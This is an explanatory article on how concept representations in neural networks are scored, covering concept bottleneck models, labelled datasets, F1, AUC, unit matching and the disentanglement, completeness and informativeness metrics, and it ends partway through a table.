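# Automatic metrics for concept representations: F1, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and their dependence on known concepts

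## Concept bottleneck models and the labels used to score them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, by computing many intermediate numbers that usually mean nothing to a person reading them. Some researchers build networks in which some of these numbers stand for concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "red wing" in a photograph or "past tense" in a sentence. Other researchers look for units in a trained network that already stand for concepts. In both cases, someone has to check whether the unit named "red wing" really tracks red wings. Doing this by eye for a hundred units and thousands of images would be tedious, so researchers compute a metric.

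Four common metrics all require data in which someone has already labeled the true concepts. F1 combines the share of a model's detections of a concept that are correct with the share of real cases that the model detects. Disentanglement measures how far each learned unit is useful for predicting only one concept, and completeness measures how far a single unit captures each concept. Informativeness measures how accurately all the units together predict the concepts.

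### From a bird photograph to a species

The metrics are easiest to follow on a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and gave it its usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They presented it as a revival of an older idea, since some face and animal recognition systems from 2009 already predicted attributes before predicting the answer.

A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder, g, takes an image x and produces k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), one for each named concept. The label predictor, f, takes these scores and produces the task label, ŷ = f(ĉ), which here is the species. The middle layer is a bottleneck because f has no other access to the image. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, the encoder is a large image network, k is 112, and the label predictor is a single linear layer that chooses among 200 species using weighted sums of the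 scores.

Suppose the photograph shows a raven, and the encoder gives "black wing" 0.95, "black bill" 0.90, "medium size" 0.8 and "large size" 0.2 (all numbers here are invented). Wing and bill count equally for crows and ravens, so the output depends on size. If "medium size" has a weight of 2 towards crow and "large size" a weight of 2 towards raven, crow gets 1.6 and raven 0.4, and the model outputs "crow". A birdwatcher notices the mistake about size and sets "large size" to 1 and "medium size" to 0, so raven gets 2 and crow gets 0. Changing a score by hand is called an intervention. The birdwatcher changed both scores because both describe size, and Koh and colleagues likewise corrected related concepts, such as all the wing colours, as a group. The intervention shows how the model's output depends on the size scores, but not what makes a bird a raven.

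### Hard and soft scores

The scores in the example are soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. An encoder normally produces an unbounded number, the logit ℓ, which the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) then maps to that range. A hard score is the result rounded to 0 or 1, usually at a threshold of 0.5. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) calls soft scores fuzzy and hard scores Boolean.

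Most CBMs use graded concept scores, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers. Graded scores make training easier and can express uncertainty, but they can also carry information beyond the concept, a problem known as leakage. For example, two birds that score 0.81 and 0.93 for "large size" both count as large after rounding, but a label predictor that sees the unrounded scores can use the difference as a clue to the species.

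Knab and colleagues point out that a concept score near 0 can mean weak evidence, definite absence or that nobody can tell. For example, Koh and colleagues ran experiments on birds in which they set the corrected value of a body part's concepts to 0 when the part was out of view, the same value that a visible part without the property would get.

Many CBMs pass logits to the label predictor because this makes training easier. A user then cannot mark a concept as present by simply entering a 1. Koh and colleagues instead set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values in the training data if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent, a choice they describe as ad hoc.

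### Three ways of training

A standard CBM is trained on triples of an image x, its recorded concept values c (the ground-truth concepts) and its task label y. Let L_C measure the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the task label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining L_C and L_Y, using an ordinary network that ignores concepts as a control. The error rates below are from their bird test images.

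| Training | What the encoder minimises | What the label predictor minimises | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) | the same, at the same time | 17.5% | none to read |

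In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and receives the encoder's imperfect scores only at test time. In sequential training, the encoder is trained first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. Joint training adjusts both parts together, so training for species accuracy can change the concept scores. The weight λ, which was 0.01 for the birds, sets how strongly the concept labels constrain those scores. The model approaches an ordinary network as λ falls towards 0 and the sequential model as λ grows very large.

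The last column matters most for the metrics. The joint model makes noticeably fewer species errors than the other two CBMs, but its concept error is almost the same, so average concept accuracy would hardly distinguish the three. Knab and colleagues associate joint training with more leakage and independent training with less. However, independent training may require concept labels for both halves of the model.

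### Concept embedding models

One number per concept is a tight limit, particularly when the list of concepts leaves out things that matter for the task. The concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues loosens it by giving each concept two vectors of m numbers, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent". A small scoring function reads both vectors and outputs a probability p̂ that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two:

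ĉ = p̂·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂)·ĉ⁻

The label predictor receives all k mixed vectors, k·m numbers in total. If p̂ is 0.1 but a user knows the concept is present, the user sets p̂ to 1 and the mixture becomes ĉ⁺ alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made such corrections during training, for each concept with probability 0.25, so that the label predictor would respond well to them.

Anyone scoring the model must decide what counts as the learned concept. The probability p̂ suits a metric that takes one number per concept, but the label predictor uses the vectors, which can contain much information that p̂ does not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues devised a separate score that also compares the vectors with ground-truth labels.

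### Where the true values come from

Some datasets need no human labelling because a program draws each image from chosen settings, and those settings are the labels. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) shows a small white shape on a black background. Of its six factors, colour is always white and the other five vary: 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which gives 737,280 images. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), also called Shapes3D, shows a coloured object in a coloured room. It varies floor, wall and object colour (10 values each), size (8), shape (4) and viewing angle (15), for 480,000 images. The factors in both datasets are also statistically independent, so knowing the floor colour, for example, doesn't help in guessing the shape.

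MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes ranging from "eyeglasses" to "oval face" and "attractive". Its creators credited the labels to a professional labelling company but didn't describe the method. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) found in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that two annotators agreed on at least 95% of images for only 12 of the 40 attributes.

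The bird pictures come from CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled each image with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. These labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", every crow got it. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species. Most later work uses this version, whose ground-truth labels describe the species more than the individual bird, so a young bird or a female with different plumage gets the same values as the rest of its species.

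| Dataset | Images | Ground-truth concepts | Source of the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | 6 factors, of which 5 vary | Settings of the drawing program |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 | 6 factors | Settings of the rendering program |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 40 binary attributes | A labelling company |
| CUB | 11,788 | 312 binary attributes, usually cut to 112 | Crowdworkers, then a vote within each species |

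The number of concepts is partly the experimenter's decision. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, counted 42 binary concepts in Shapes3D, which matches one concept for each value of every factor except viewing angle. They used 39 of CelebA's 40 attributes as concepts and the remaining one, gender, as the task label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used only 6 CelebA attributes, deliberately too few for a task with 256 classes. Two scores reported on CelebA may therefore be based on quite different sets of concepts.

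### Who supplies the concepts

In the CBMs described so far, people chose the concepts and either labelled the training images or wrote the program that did. This is expensive, so many newer CBMs use a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on both images and text, to label the images. The designer writes the concepts as short phrases, and the VLM estimates whether each phrase fits each image. Debole and colleagues compared several such designs. Label-free CBM uses CLIP, a VLM that converts images and phrases into vectors, and trains the CBM's encoder to reproduce the similarity between the image and phrase vectors. LaBo skips the encoder and feeds such similarities directly to the label predictor. VLG-CBM uses an object detector that responds to text, which supplies yes-or-no labels and a box around where the concept appears.

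A third approach starts without a list of concepts. In Discover-then-Name CBM, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's internal activity as many units, few of which are active at once. The method then names each unit using the text that CLIP places closest to it. Knab and colleagues describe this as a reversal of order, since the method finds a pattern before giving it a meaning.

The three settings differ in how easy the result is to score. When people supplied the training labels, held-out images with the same kind of labels can be used for scoring. A CBM trained by a VLM needs no human labels until evaluation, and none then if the evaluator is willing to score it against the VLM's own labels. Debole and colleagues gave every model they compared the dataset's own list of concepts, so that each learned score had a human-labelled counterpart. They left out Discover-then-Name because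 it does not accept a list in advance. To score a model of that kind, an evaluator first has to decide which discovered unit, if any, matches each known concept.

### Two tables

All of these metrics compare two tables that have one row per image. The first holds the learned scores, with a column for each unit, and any trained model can fill it in. The second holds the true values, with a column for each ground-truth concept. For Shapes3D, the second table is a file of 480,000 rows and 6 columns. F1 compares one column with the matching column in the other table. Disentanglement and completeness measure how all the columns of one table relate to all the columns of the other, and informativeness measures how well the first table as a whole predicts the second.

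Without the second table, no score can be computed, because the formula lacks one of its inputs. The same is true for any single column that is missing. If a bird model has a unit that responds precisely to wet feathers, and CUB has no attribute for wet feathers, there are no matching labels from which to compute the unit's F1. Disentanglement measures only how the unit relates to the attributes that CUB does have.

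PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a tutorial for a software library, explicitly assumes a dataset of inputs, true concepts and task labels. Its test of interventions also needs the true concepts, because it copies them over the predicted ones. The tutorial also defines "completeness" as the CBM's task performance divided by that of an unrestricted network. In its traffic-light example, these are 94.67% and 97.58%, a ratio of 97%. This ratio measures task sufficiency, the degree to which the concepts are enough to predict the task label, which is different from completeness in the sense of one unit per concept.

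### Probes, entropy and mutual information

Three tools for relating the tables recur in the literature. One is the probe, a small predictor trained on a network's internal numbers to find out what information they hold. To test for "black wing", one collects the internal numbers for many birds, fits a simple model that predicts the true label from them, and measures its accuracy on new birds. If half the birds have black wings, a probe that is right half the time does no better than guessing. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary bird network and got about 9% of concept values wrong, compared with 3% when they read the scores directly from a CBM. They caution that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network's output depends on it.

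Entropy measures uncertainty. For a concept that is present with probability p it is

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

in units of bits. If half the birds have black wings, H is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no concept can have. If 90% do, H falls to about 0.47 bits, since "yes" is already a good guess. If all of them do, H is 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Suppose again that half the birds have black wings, and that a hard score agrees with the true label 90% of the time, whether or not the wings are black. The label's entropy is 1 bit without the score and 0.47 bits with it, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A score that agrees half the time carries 0 bits. A score that is always wrong has zero accuracy but carries the full 1 bit, because a reader who knows it is always wrong can reverse it.

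## F1 and other scores that check one concept at a time

The simplest way to check a unit named "red wing" is to compare its score for each image with that image's true label for red wings and ignore every other concept.

### Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy

Suppose 20 of 1,000 images show a red wing, and a detector gives a hard score of 1 to 40 images. Of those 40, 15 show a red wing (true positives, TP) and 25 do not (false positives, FP). The detector misses the other 5 images with a red wing (false negatives, FN) and correctly gives 0 to the remaining 955 images (true negatives, TN).

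Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 15/40 = 0.375

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 15/20 = 0.75

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 30/60 = 0.5

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. This is useful because a detector can easily get a high value for one of them alone. If 2% of images contain the concept, a detector that outputs 1 for every image has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.51, but F1 is only 0.04.

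Accuracy is the share of all images that the detector gets right, (TP + TN) / 1,000, or 97% in this example. A detector that outputs 0 for every image has a higher accuracy, 98%, but its F1 is 0 because it never finds a red wing. The two scores differ because accuracy counts true negatives, which are plentiful and easy to get right when a concept is rare, and F1 leaves them out.

The problem also affects concepts that are less rare. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts Worth Having* that 12% of concept values are positive in Derma (skin lesion images), 14% in Shapes3D, 20% in CUB and 22% in CelebA. A model that always answered "absent" would therefore be 78% to 88% accurate.

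### Thresholds and AUC

Counting detections requires choosing a threshold to convert each soft score into a yes or no. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same detector might perform at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Red wings found, of 20 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 82 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 97.0% |
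| 0.7 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 98.4% |

F1 doubles between the first row and the last, though the model is the same. A low F1 can therefore mean a poor model or just a poor threshold. Evaluators can look for a better threshold, but they should do so on images they don't use for the final score.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of images without the concept that the detector wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score or converting logits to probabilities doesn't change the AUC, because the images stay in the same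 order.

This makes AUC convenient for comparing models whose scores are on different scales, which is partly why Debole and colleagues chose it to compare VLM-trained CBMs.

However, AUC can look very good when a concept is rare. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.93, yet at a threshold of 0.5, 25 of the 40 detections are wrong. These false alarms barely affect the ROC curve because they are only 2.6% of the 980 negative images. F1 has the opposite weakness, since it depends on how common the concept is. If the same 20 red wings were among 10,000 images and the detector flagged the same 2.6% of negatives, there would be about 255 false alarms and F1 would fall to 0.10, while AUC would not change.

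The two can also rank models differently. In *Unsupervised learning for concept detection in medical images* (2018), one set of image features had a slightly better AUC, but another did slightly better at the chosen thresholds.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics by deliberately damaging the labels. They took units from vision and language models, paired each with its correct concept, and deleted half of the concept's positive labels at random. A useful metric should then fall. On average across their settings, F1 fell for 94% of the units, AUC for 53% and accuracy for 24%. When they instead doubled the number of positive labels by adding random false ones, F1 and AUC fell for almost every unit and accuracy for 70%. (They call this version of AUC "inverse AUC", because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction.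 This also swaps precision and recall.)

The red wings example shows why AUC does badly on the first test. Suppose a detector is perfect and someone deletes 10 of the 20 positive labels. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, because half of the detections now count as false alarms. AUC falls only to 0.995, because those false alarms are only 10 of the 990 images now labeled negative.

### Averaging over concepts

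A model with 112 concepts has 112 F1 scores, and there are two common ways to combine them. Macro averaging computes F1 for each concept and takes the mean, so every concept counts equally. Micro averaging adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all concepts and computes one F1 from the totals, so common concepts count more.

Suppose the model also detects "black bill", which is present in 500 of the 1,000 images, and finds 450 of them with 50 false positives. F1 for that concept is 0.9. With 0.5 for "red wing", the macro average is 0.70. The micro average uses 465 true positives, 75 false positives and 55 false negatives, which gives 0.88, so the poor result for "red wing" has little effect on it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CUB's attributes for *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*,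 and it had a similar gap, with a micro F1 of 0.58 and a macro F1 of 0.42.

"Macro F1" can also mean the average of two F1 scores for a single concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". The detector that always outputs 0 then gets 0 for "present" and 0.99 for "absent", so its score is 0.49 instead of 0. Debole and colleagues seem to use this version in *Concepts Worth Having*. One of their models has an AUC of 0.50 on the skin lesions, no better than chance, but a macro F1 of 0.42. Only 12% of the values are positive, so guessing could not get much above 0.2 on F1 for "present" alone. Such scores are not comparable with F1 scores from a paper that counts only "present".

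### Ten colours, one of them true

Some concepts exclude one another. An object in Shapes3D has exactly one of ten colours, so its colour labels are a single 1 and nine 0s. Scoring these as ten separate concepts makes a poor model look better than it is. A model that outputs 0 for all ten gets 90% of the labels right without ever predicting a colour. A model that picks a colour at random is correct only 10% of the time, but it gets 82% of the labels right, because a wrong pick makes only two of the ten labels wrong, those for the picked colour and the true colour.

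Colour is better treated as one concept with ten possible values. The evaluator takes the colour with the highest score as the model's answer and counts how often it is correct. This also prevents an object from being given two colours or none, which can happen with separate thresholds. If some colours are much rarer than others, the evaluator can compute F1 for each colour from these answers and take the macro average.

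The model itself can follow the same rule. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues pass the colour scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, so a higher probability for red lowers the others. A softmax would be wrong for concepts that can be true together, such as the colours black and white on a bird's wing.

Exclusive values also affect averages, because a concept with more values gets more weight. The 42 yes-or-no concepts in Shapes3D include 30 colours, for the floor, wall and object, but only 4 shapes, so colour has 71% of the weight in a plain macro average and shape less than 10%. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid this by averaging within each concept before averaging across concepts. They use sentences labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain), with one yes-or-no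 variable for each value, such as "positive sentiment".

### Matching units that have no names

Before scoring an SAE, an evaluator has to match its unnamed units to the known concepts. Klotz and colleagues count a unit as active whenever its value is above 0, compute its F1 against each concept, and match each concept to the unit with the highest F1.

An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why precision or recall alone is not enough. A unit is active for images of two dogs and a cat, but not for images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Its precision is 1 for both "pet" and "animal", since every image that activates it shows a pet, which is also an animal. Its recall is 1 for both "pet" and "dog", since it is active for all the pets, including both dogs. Only "pet" has an F1 of 1, compared with 0.8 for "dog" and 0.67 for "animal".

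Another option is to match by correlation, which needs no threshold. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) summarises the result for all the concepts together. Let z₁ to z_d be the true values of d concepts, and let π be an assignment that gives each concept j its own unit, ẑ_π(j). Then

MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

MCC is 1 if every concept has a unit that matches it apart from scaling, shifting and a change of sign. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers from two fields that try to recover the hidden factors behind data, and found that 25 used MCC, more than any other metric. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) is a recent paper that uses it.

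Mueller and colleagues match each concept to its most correlated unit, even if that unit is also matched to another concept. Suppose unit A has a correlation of 0.7 with "red" and 0.6 with "large", and unit B has 0.6 with "red" and 0.1 with "large". Taking the best unit for each concept selects A both times and gives a mean correlation of 0.65, which doesn't show that A responds to both concepts. If the units must differ, the best assignment is A for "large" and B for "red", which gives a mean of 0.60.

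Both methods also give a low score when several units share a concept. If one unit responds to dark red wings and another to bright red wings, each has a recall of about half, although together they cover the concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match groups of units. They pick the best unit, set aside the positive images it covers, and add the unit that best matches the rest, repeating this until another unit no longer raises F1. The group counts as active if any of its units is. On CUB, groups scored higher than single units for every type of SAE they tried.

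### The best of ten thousand units

An SAE can have thousands of units, so some will match a concept by luck. In the earlier example of 20 red wings among 1,000 images, a unit active on 20 random images would include 0.4 red wings on average, for an F1 of 0.02. But among 10,000 such units, the best would almost certainly include at least four, for an F1 of at least 0.2. An evaluator who reported only the best match would report a score at least ten times the average, even though the units carry no information.

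The same happens with correlations. For n images, the correlation between a concept and a random unit typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n. Joshi and colleagues show that the largest of m such correlations is about

√(2 ln m / n)

For 10,000 units and 1,000 images, this is 0.14. With only 100 images it is 0.43, which could easily be mistaken for a real match. In their simulations, pure noise reached an MCC of 0.83 with twice as many images as units, but the samples were very small. Adding images lowers the value much more than removing units does, because the number of units, m, appears only inside a logarithm in the formula.

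One protection is a held-out split, where the evaluator chooses the matching unit on some of the images and computes its score on the others. The lucky unit's F1 of 0.2 would then fall to about 0.02. The two sets have to be fully separate. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for the SAE units that belong to a concept, holds out 20% of the concept's images and never puts patches of the same image in both sets.

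An untrained SAE with random weights still computes its units from the image, so some of them will track real properties and score reasonably well even on new images. Comparing a trained SAE with this random baseline shows how much the training added. Klotz and colleagues found that the matching scores of untrained SAEs rose as the number of units grew from 128 to 4,096, so they subtract the untrained score from the trained one.

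Selected units sometimes score only slightly higher than random ones. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested a classifier that uses selected SAE units from language models answering multiple-choice questions. The classifier had an average AUC of 0.775 and an F1 of 0.674, compared with 0.761 and 0.659 when it used randomly chosen units. Without this baseline, a reader might credit the selection with nearly all of the performance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines did as well as trained SAEs on several standard tests.

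Researchers who want more than the single best unit for a concept can also limit the expected share of false matches in their list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the units that have similar statistics but no link of their own to the label. The method selects a unit only if the unit scores higher than its copy by a large enough margin. With the limit set at 10%, it selected 129 units.

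### Correct scores for the wrong reasons

Precision, recall, F1, AUC and correlation all compare a model's outputs with labels, so they can't show what in the image produced an output. In the usual version of CUB, all crows share the same labels, so a detector could recognise crows by their bills and score perfectly on "black wing", even in photographs where the wing is hidden. Klotz and colleagues warn that a matched unit may respond to the background, or to something that often appears with the concept. If nearly all the ducks in a dataset are on water, a unit that responds to water will have a high F1 for "webbed feet". Testing on new images from the same dataset would not reveal the mistake, because nearly all the ducks in them would be on water too.

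These metrics also miss leakage. Debole and colleagues illustrate leakage with a "young" score for CelebA that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that the person is male. F1 depends only on whether each score is above or below the threshold, so it doesn't change if the scores above the threshold vary in any way but stay above it. AUC allows nearly as much freedom, because it doesn't change when images that show the concept swap scores with each other.

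## How disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are computed

Scores such as F1 and AUC compare one unit with one concept. They can't show whether a "red wing" unit also carries information about bills, or whether five other units carry information about red wings. To find out, an evaluator has to relate all the units to all the concepts at once. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed a popular way to do this, using measures of disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, often shortened to DCI.

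Ideally, each concept has one unit, which responds only to that concept. If the model has more units than there are concepts, the spare units should be dead, meaning they don't help predict any concept.

This ideal does not depend on the units' names. Suppose a CBM's "red wing" unit tracked black bills and its "black bill" unit tracked red wings. Both units would probably have a poor F1, but all three DCI scores could still be perfect.

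### The importance matrix

Suppose a model has L units and the dataset has K ground-truth concepts. The evaluator runs the model on every image and records the values of the units. For each concept, the evaluator then trains a probe to predict the concept's true value from all L units.

The next step is to measure how much each probe relies on each unit. These measurements form the importance matrix R, which has one row per unit and one column per concept. The entry R_ij is the non-negative importance of unit i for predicting concept j.

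Eastwood and Williams obtained R in two ways, with the lasso and with a random forest. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. They first rescaled all units and concepts to have the same mean and variance, so that the weights were comparable, and then used the absolute value of each weight as the importance. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts images by applying yes-or-no tests such as "is unit 4 above 0.3?", and the importance of a unit is the share of these tests that use it.

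Researchers have applied both approaches to concept-based models. Debole and colleagues trained a non-linear probe, such as a random forest, to predict the true concepts from a CBM's scores. *GlanceNets* (2022) used the weights of a linear map and called the resulting disentanglement score "alignment".

### Disentanglement and completeness

Disentanglement depends on the rows of R. The evaluator divides each row by its total, so that its entries add up to 1:

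P_ij = R_ij / (R_i1 + … + R_iK)

The row now shows how unit i's importance is distributed over the concepts. Its entropy is 0 if all the importance falls on one concept and largest if every concept gets an equal share. The unit's score is 1 minus this entropy:

D_i = 1 − H_K(P_i), where H_K(P_i) = −Σⱼ P_ij · log_K P_ij

Terms with P_ij = 0 count as 0. To get one number for the model, the evaluator averages the D_i with weights ρ_i, the share of all the importance in the matrix that belongs to unit i:

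D = Σᵢ ρ_i · D_i, where ρ_i = Σⱼ R_ij / Σᵢⱼ R_ij

Because of the weights, a dead unit has almost no effect on D.

Completeness does the same for the columns. Each column shows how a concept's importance is distributed over the units:

Q_ij = R_ij / (R_1j + … + R_Lj)

C_j = 1 − H_L(Q_j), where H_L(Q_j) = −Σᵢ Q_ij · log_L Q_ij

C = (1/K) · Σⱼ C_j

*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) gives another way to read these formulas. If we rescale R so that its entries add up to 1, we can treat each entry as the probability of drawing that cell at random. Disentanglement is then 1 minus the uncertainty about the concept that remains once we know the unit, and completeness is 1 minus the uncertainty about the unit that remains once we know the concept.

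### Two small matrices

In this example, a model has three units and a dataset has two concepts, A and B. In the first matrix, units 1 and 2 represent concept A equally, and unit 3 represents concept B.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1 |

Every row has only one entry above 0, so each unit has an entropy of 0 and a score of 1. Disentanglement is therefore 1.

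The column for concept A is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its entropy is log₃ 2, or about 0.63, so C_A is about 0.37. Concept B depends on a single unit, so C_B is 1. Completeness is the average of 0.37 and 1, or about 0.68.

In the second matrix, unit 1 alone predicts both concepts.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the row for unit 1 by its total gives (0.5, 0.5). The entropy of this row is log₂ 2 = 1, so D_1 is 0. Units 2 and 3 have no importance and therefore no weight, so disentanglement is 0. Each column has only one entry above 0, so completeness is 1.

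A single unit can hold two concepts in this way. Suppose A is "red wing", B is "black bill", and unit 1 outputs 0 for a bird with neither, 1 for a black bill only, 2 for a red wing only and 3 for both. Anyone who knows this code can read both concepts from the unit. But a change in its value could mean a change in the wing, the bill or both, so the unit does not stand for a single concept. In the first matrix, a reader has to check two units to learn about A, but neither unit mixes A with B.

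### What the logarithm's base does

Disentanglement uses logarithms to base K, the number of concepts, and completeness uses base L, the number of units. The largest possible entropy over n options is log n, which equals 1 in base n, so both scores stay between 0 and 1, as Dang-Nhu points out.

They also make the scores depend on the number of concepts and units. A unit that is equally important for two concepts scores 1 − log_K 2, which is 0 when the dataset has two concepts but 0.85 with the 112 concepts usually taken from CUB. The unit mixes two concepts in both cases, and its score is higher on CUB only because there are 110 other concepts for which it is unimportant.

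Completeness behaves the same way. If seven dead units are added to the first matrix above, C_A rises from 0.37 to 0.70 and the average from 0.68 to 0.85, although the useful units haven't changed. This matters most for SAEs, because they have so many units. When m units share a concept equally, its completeness is 1 − log_L m. A completeness of 0.5 therefore corresponds to about 3 units sharing the concept in a model with 10 units, but 100 in a model with 10,000. Comparisons are safest between models with the same number of units and the same list of concepts. Eastwood and Williams gave every model in their experiments ten units.

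### Informativeness and the strength of the probe

The entropies depend only on how importance is distributed, not on how well the probes predict, so a probe that relies on a single unit could still be nearly useless. Informativeness measures predictive performance separately, using the probes' error on images they were not trained on.

In the 2018 version, informativeness is the error itself, so lower is better. The error is 0 for perfect predictions and 1 for a probe no better than always guessing the average. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, an extension of the framework, turned the scale around so that 1 is the best score:

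I_j = 1 − (average loss of the probe for concept j)

I = (1/K) · Σⱼ I_j

The loss can be any suitable measure of error. Joshi and colleagues use 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in a concept that the probe explains, which makes informativeness the average R². Mueller and colleagues use the probe's accuracy. Accuracy can be misleading when concepts are rare, but in their sentences the values of each concept were about equally common by default.

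The result also depends on how complicated a relationship the probe can learn. For the unit that outputs 0, 1, 2 or 3, suppose that red wings and black bills each occur in half the images, independently of each other. A linear probe can only capture that higher values make each concept more likely. It explains 80% of the variation in "red wing" and 20% in "black bill", so the average R² is 0.5. A decision tree can learn that 1 and 3 both mean a black bill, and it predicts both concepts perfectly.

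In general, if a stronger probe can learn everything a weaker one can, its lowest possible error is no higher than the weaker probe's. With enough training data, using the stronger probe therefore raises informativeness or leaves it the same, without any change to the model or its units.

The probe also affects disentanglement. For the same unit, the linear probes' rescaled weights are about 0.89 for "red wing" and 0.45 for "black bill". Using these weights directly as importances gives a disentanglement of 0.08 instead of 0, because the unit seems to be mainly about wings. Eastwood and colleagues require every column of R to sum to 1, which makes both entries 1 and disentanglement 0 again. Their rule counts all concepts equally, however well the probes predict them.

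Eastwood and Williams saw the effect of the probe in their experiment. They generated 200,000 images of a teapot with five independent factors: the horizontal and vertical viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. After setting aside some combinations of factors, they compared four ways of turning an image into ten numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard linear method. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, and a β-VAE is a VAE designed to keep factors separate. InfoGAN generates images from a set of numbers while a second part of the network learns to recover those numbers from the images.

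| Model | D, lasso | D, forest | C, lasso | C, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN had the lowest error by a wide margin with the lasso, but the VAE had the lowest with the random forest. The VAE's error for the vertical viewing angle fell from 0.60 with the lasso to 0.09 with the random forest. Its units held plenty of information about the factors, but in a form that a linear probe could not use.

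Low completeness can result from the factor itself rather than a flaw in the model, as the teapot's horizontal viewing angle shows. A full turn brings the teapot back to where it started, so a single number that varies smoothly cannot track the angle all the way round. InfoGAN used several units for it, two of which resembled the sine and cosine of the angle. With the random forest, InfoGAN's completeness was 0.59 for this factor and at least 0.91 for each of the other four.

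### Where the ground-truth labels enter

The table lists the steps in order. "Directly" means the step uses the true values themselves, and "indirectly" means it uses something derived from them.

| Step | Use of ground-truth labels |
|---|---|
| Run the model and record its units | None |
| Train one probe per concept | Directly, as the values to predict |
| Choose the probe's settings on validation images | Directly, to measure the error |
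| Read off the importance matrix R | Indirectly, through the trained probes |
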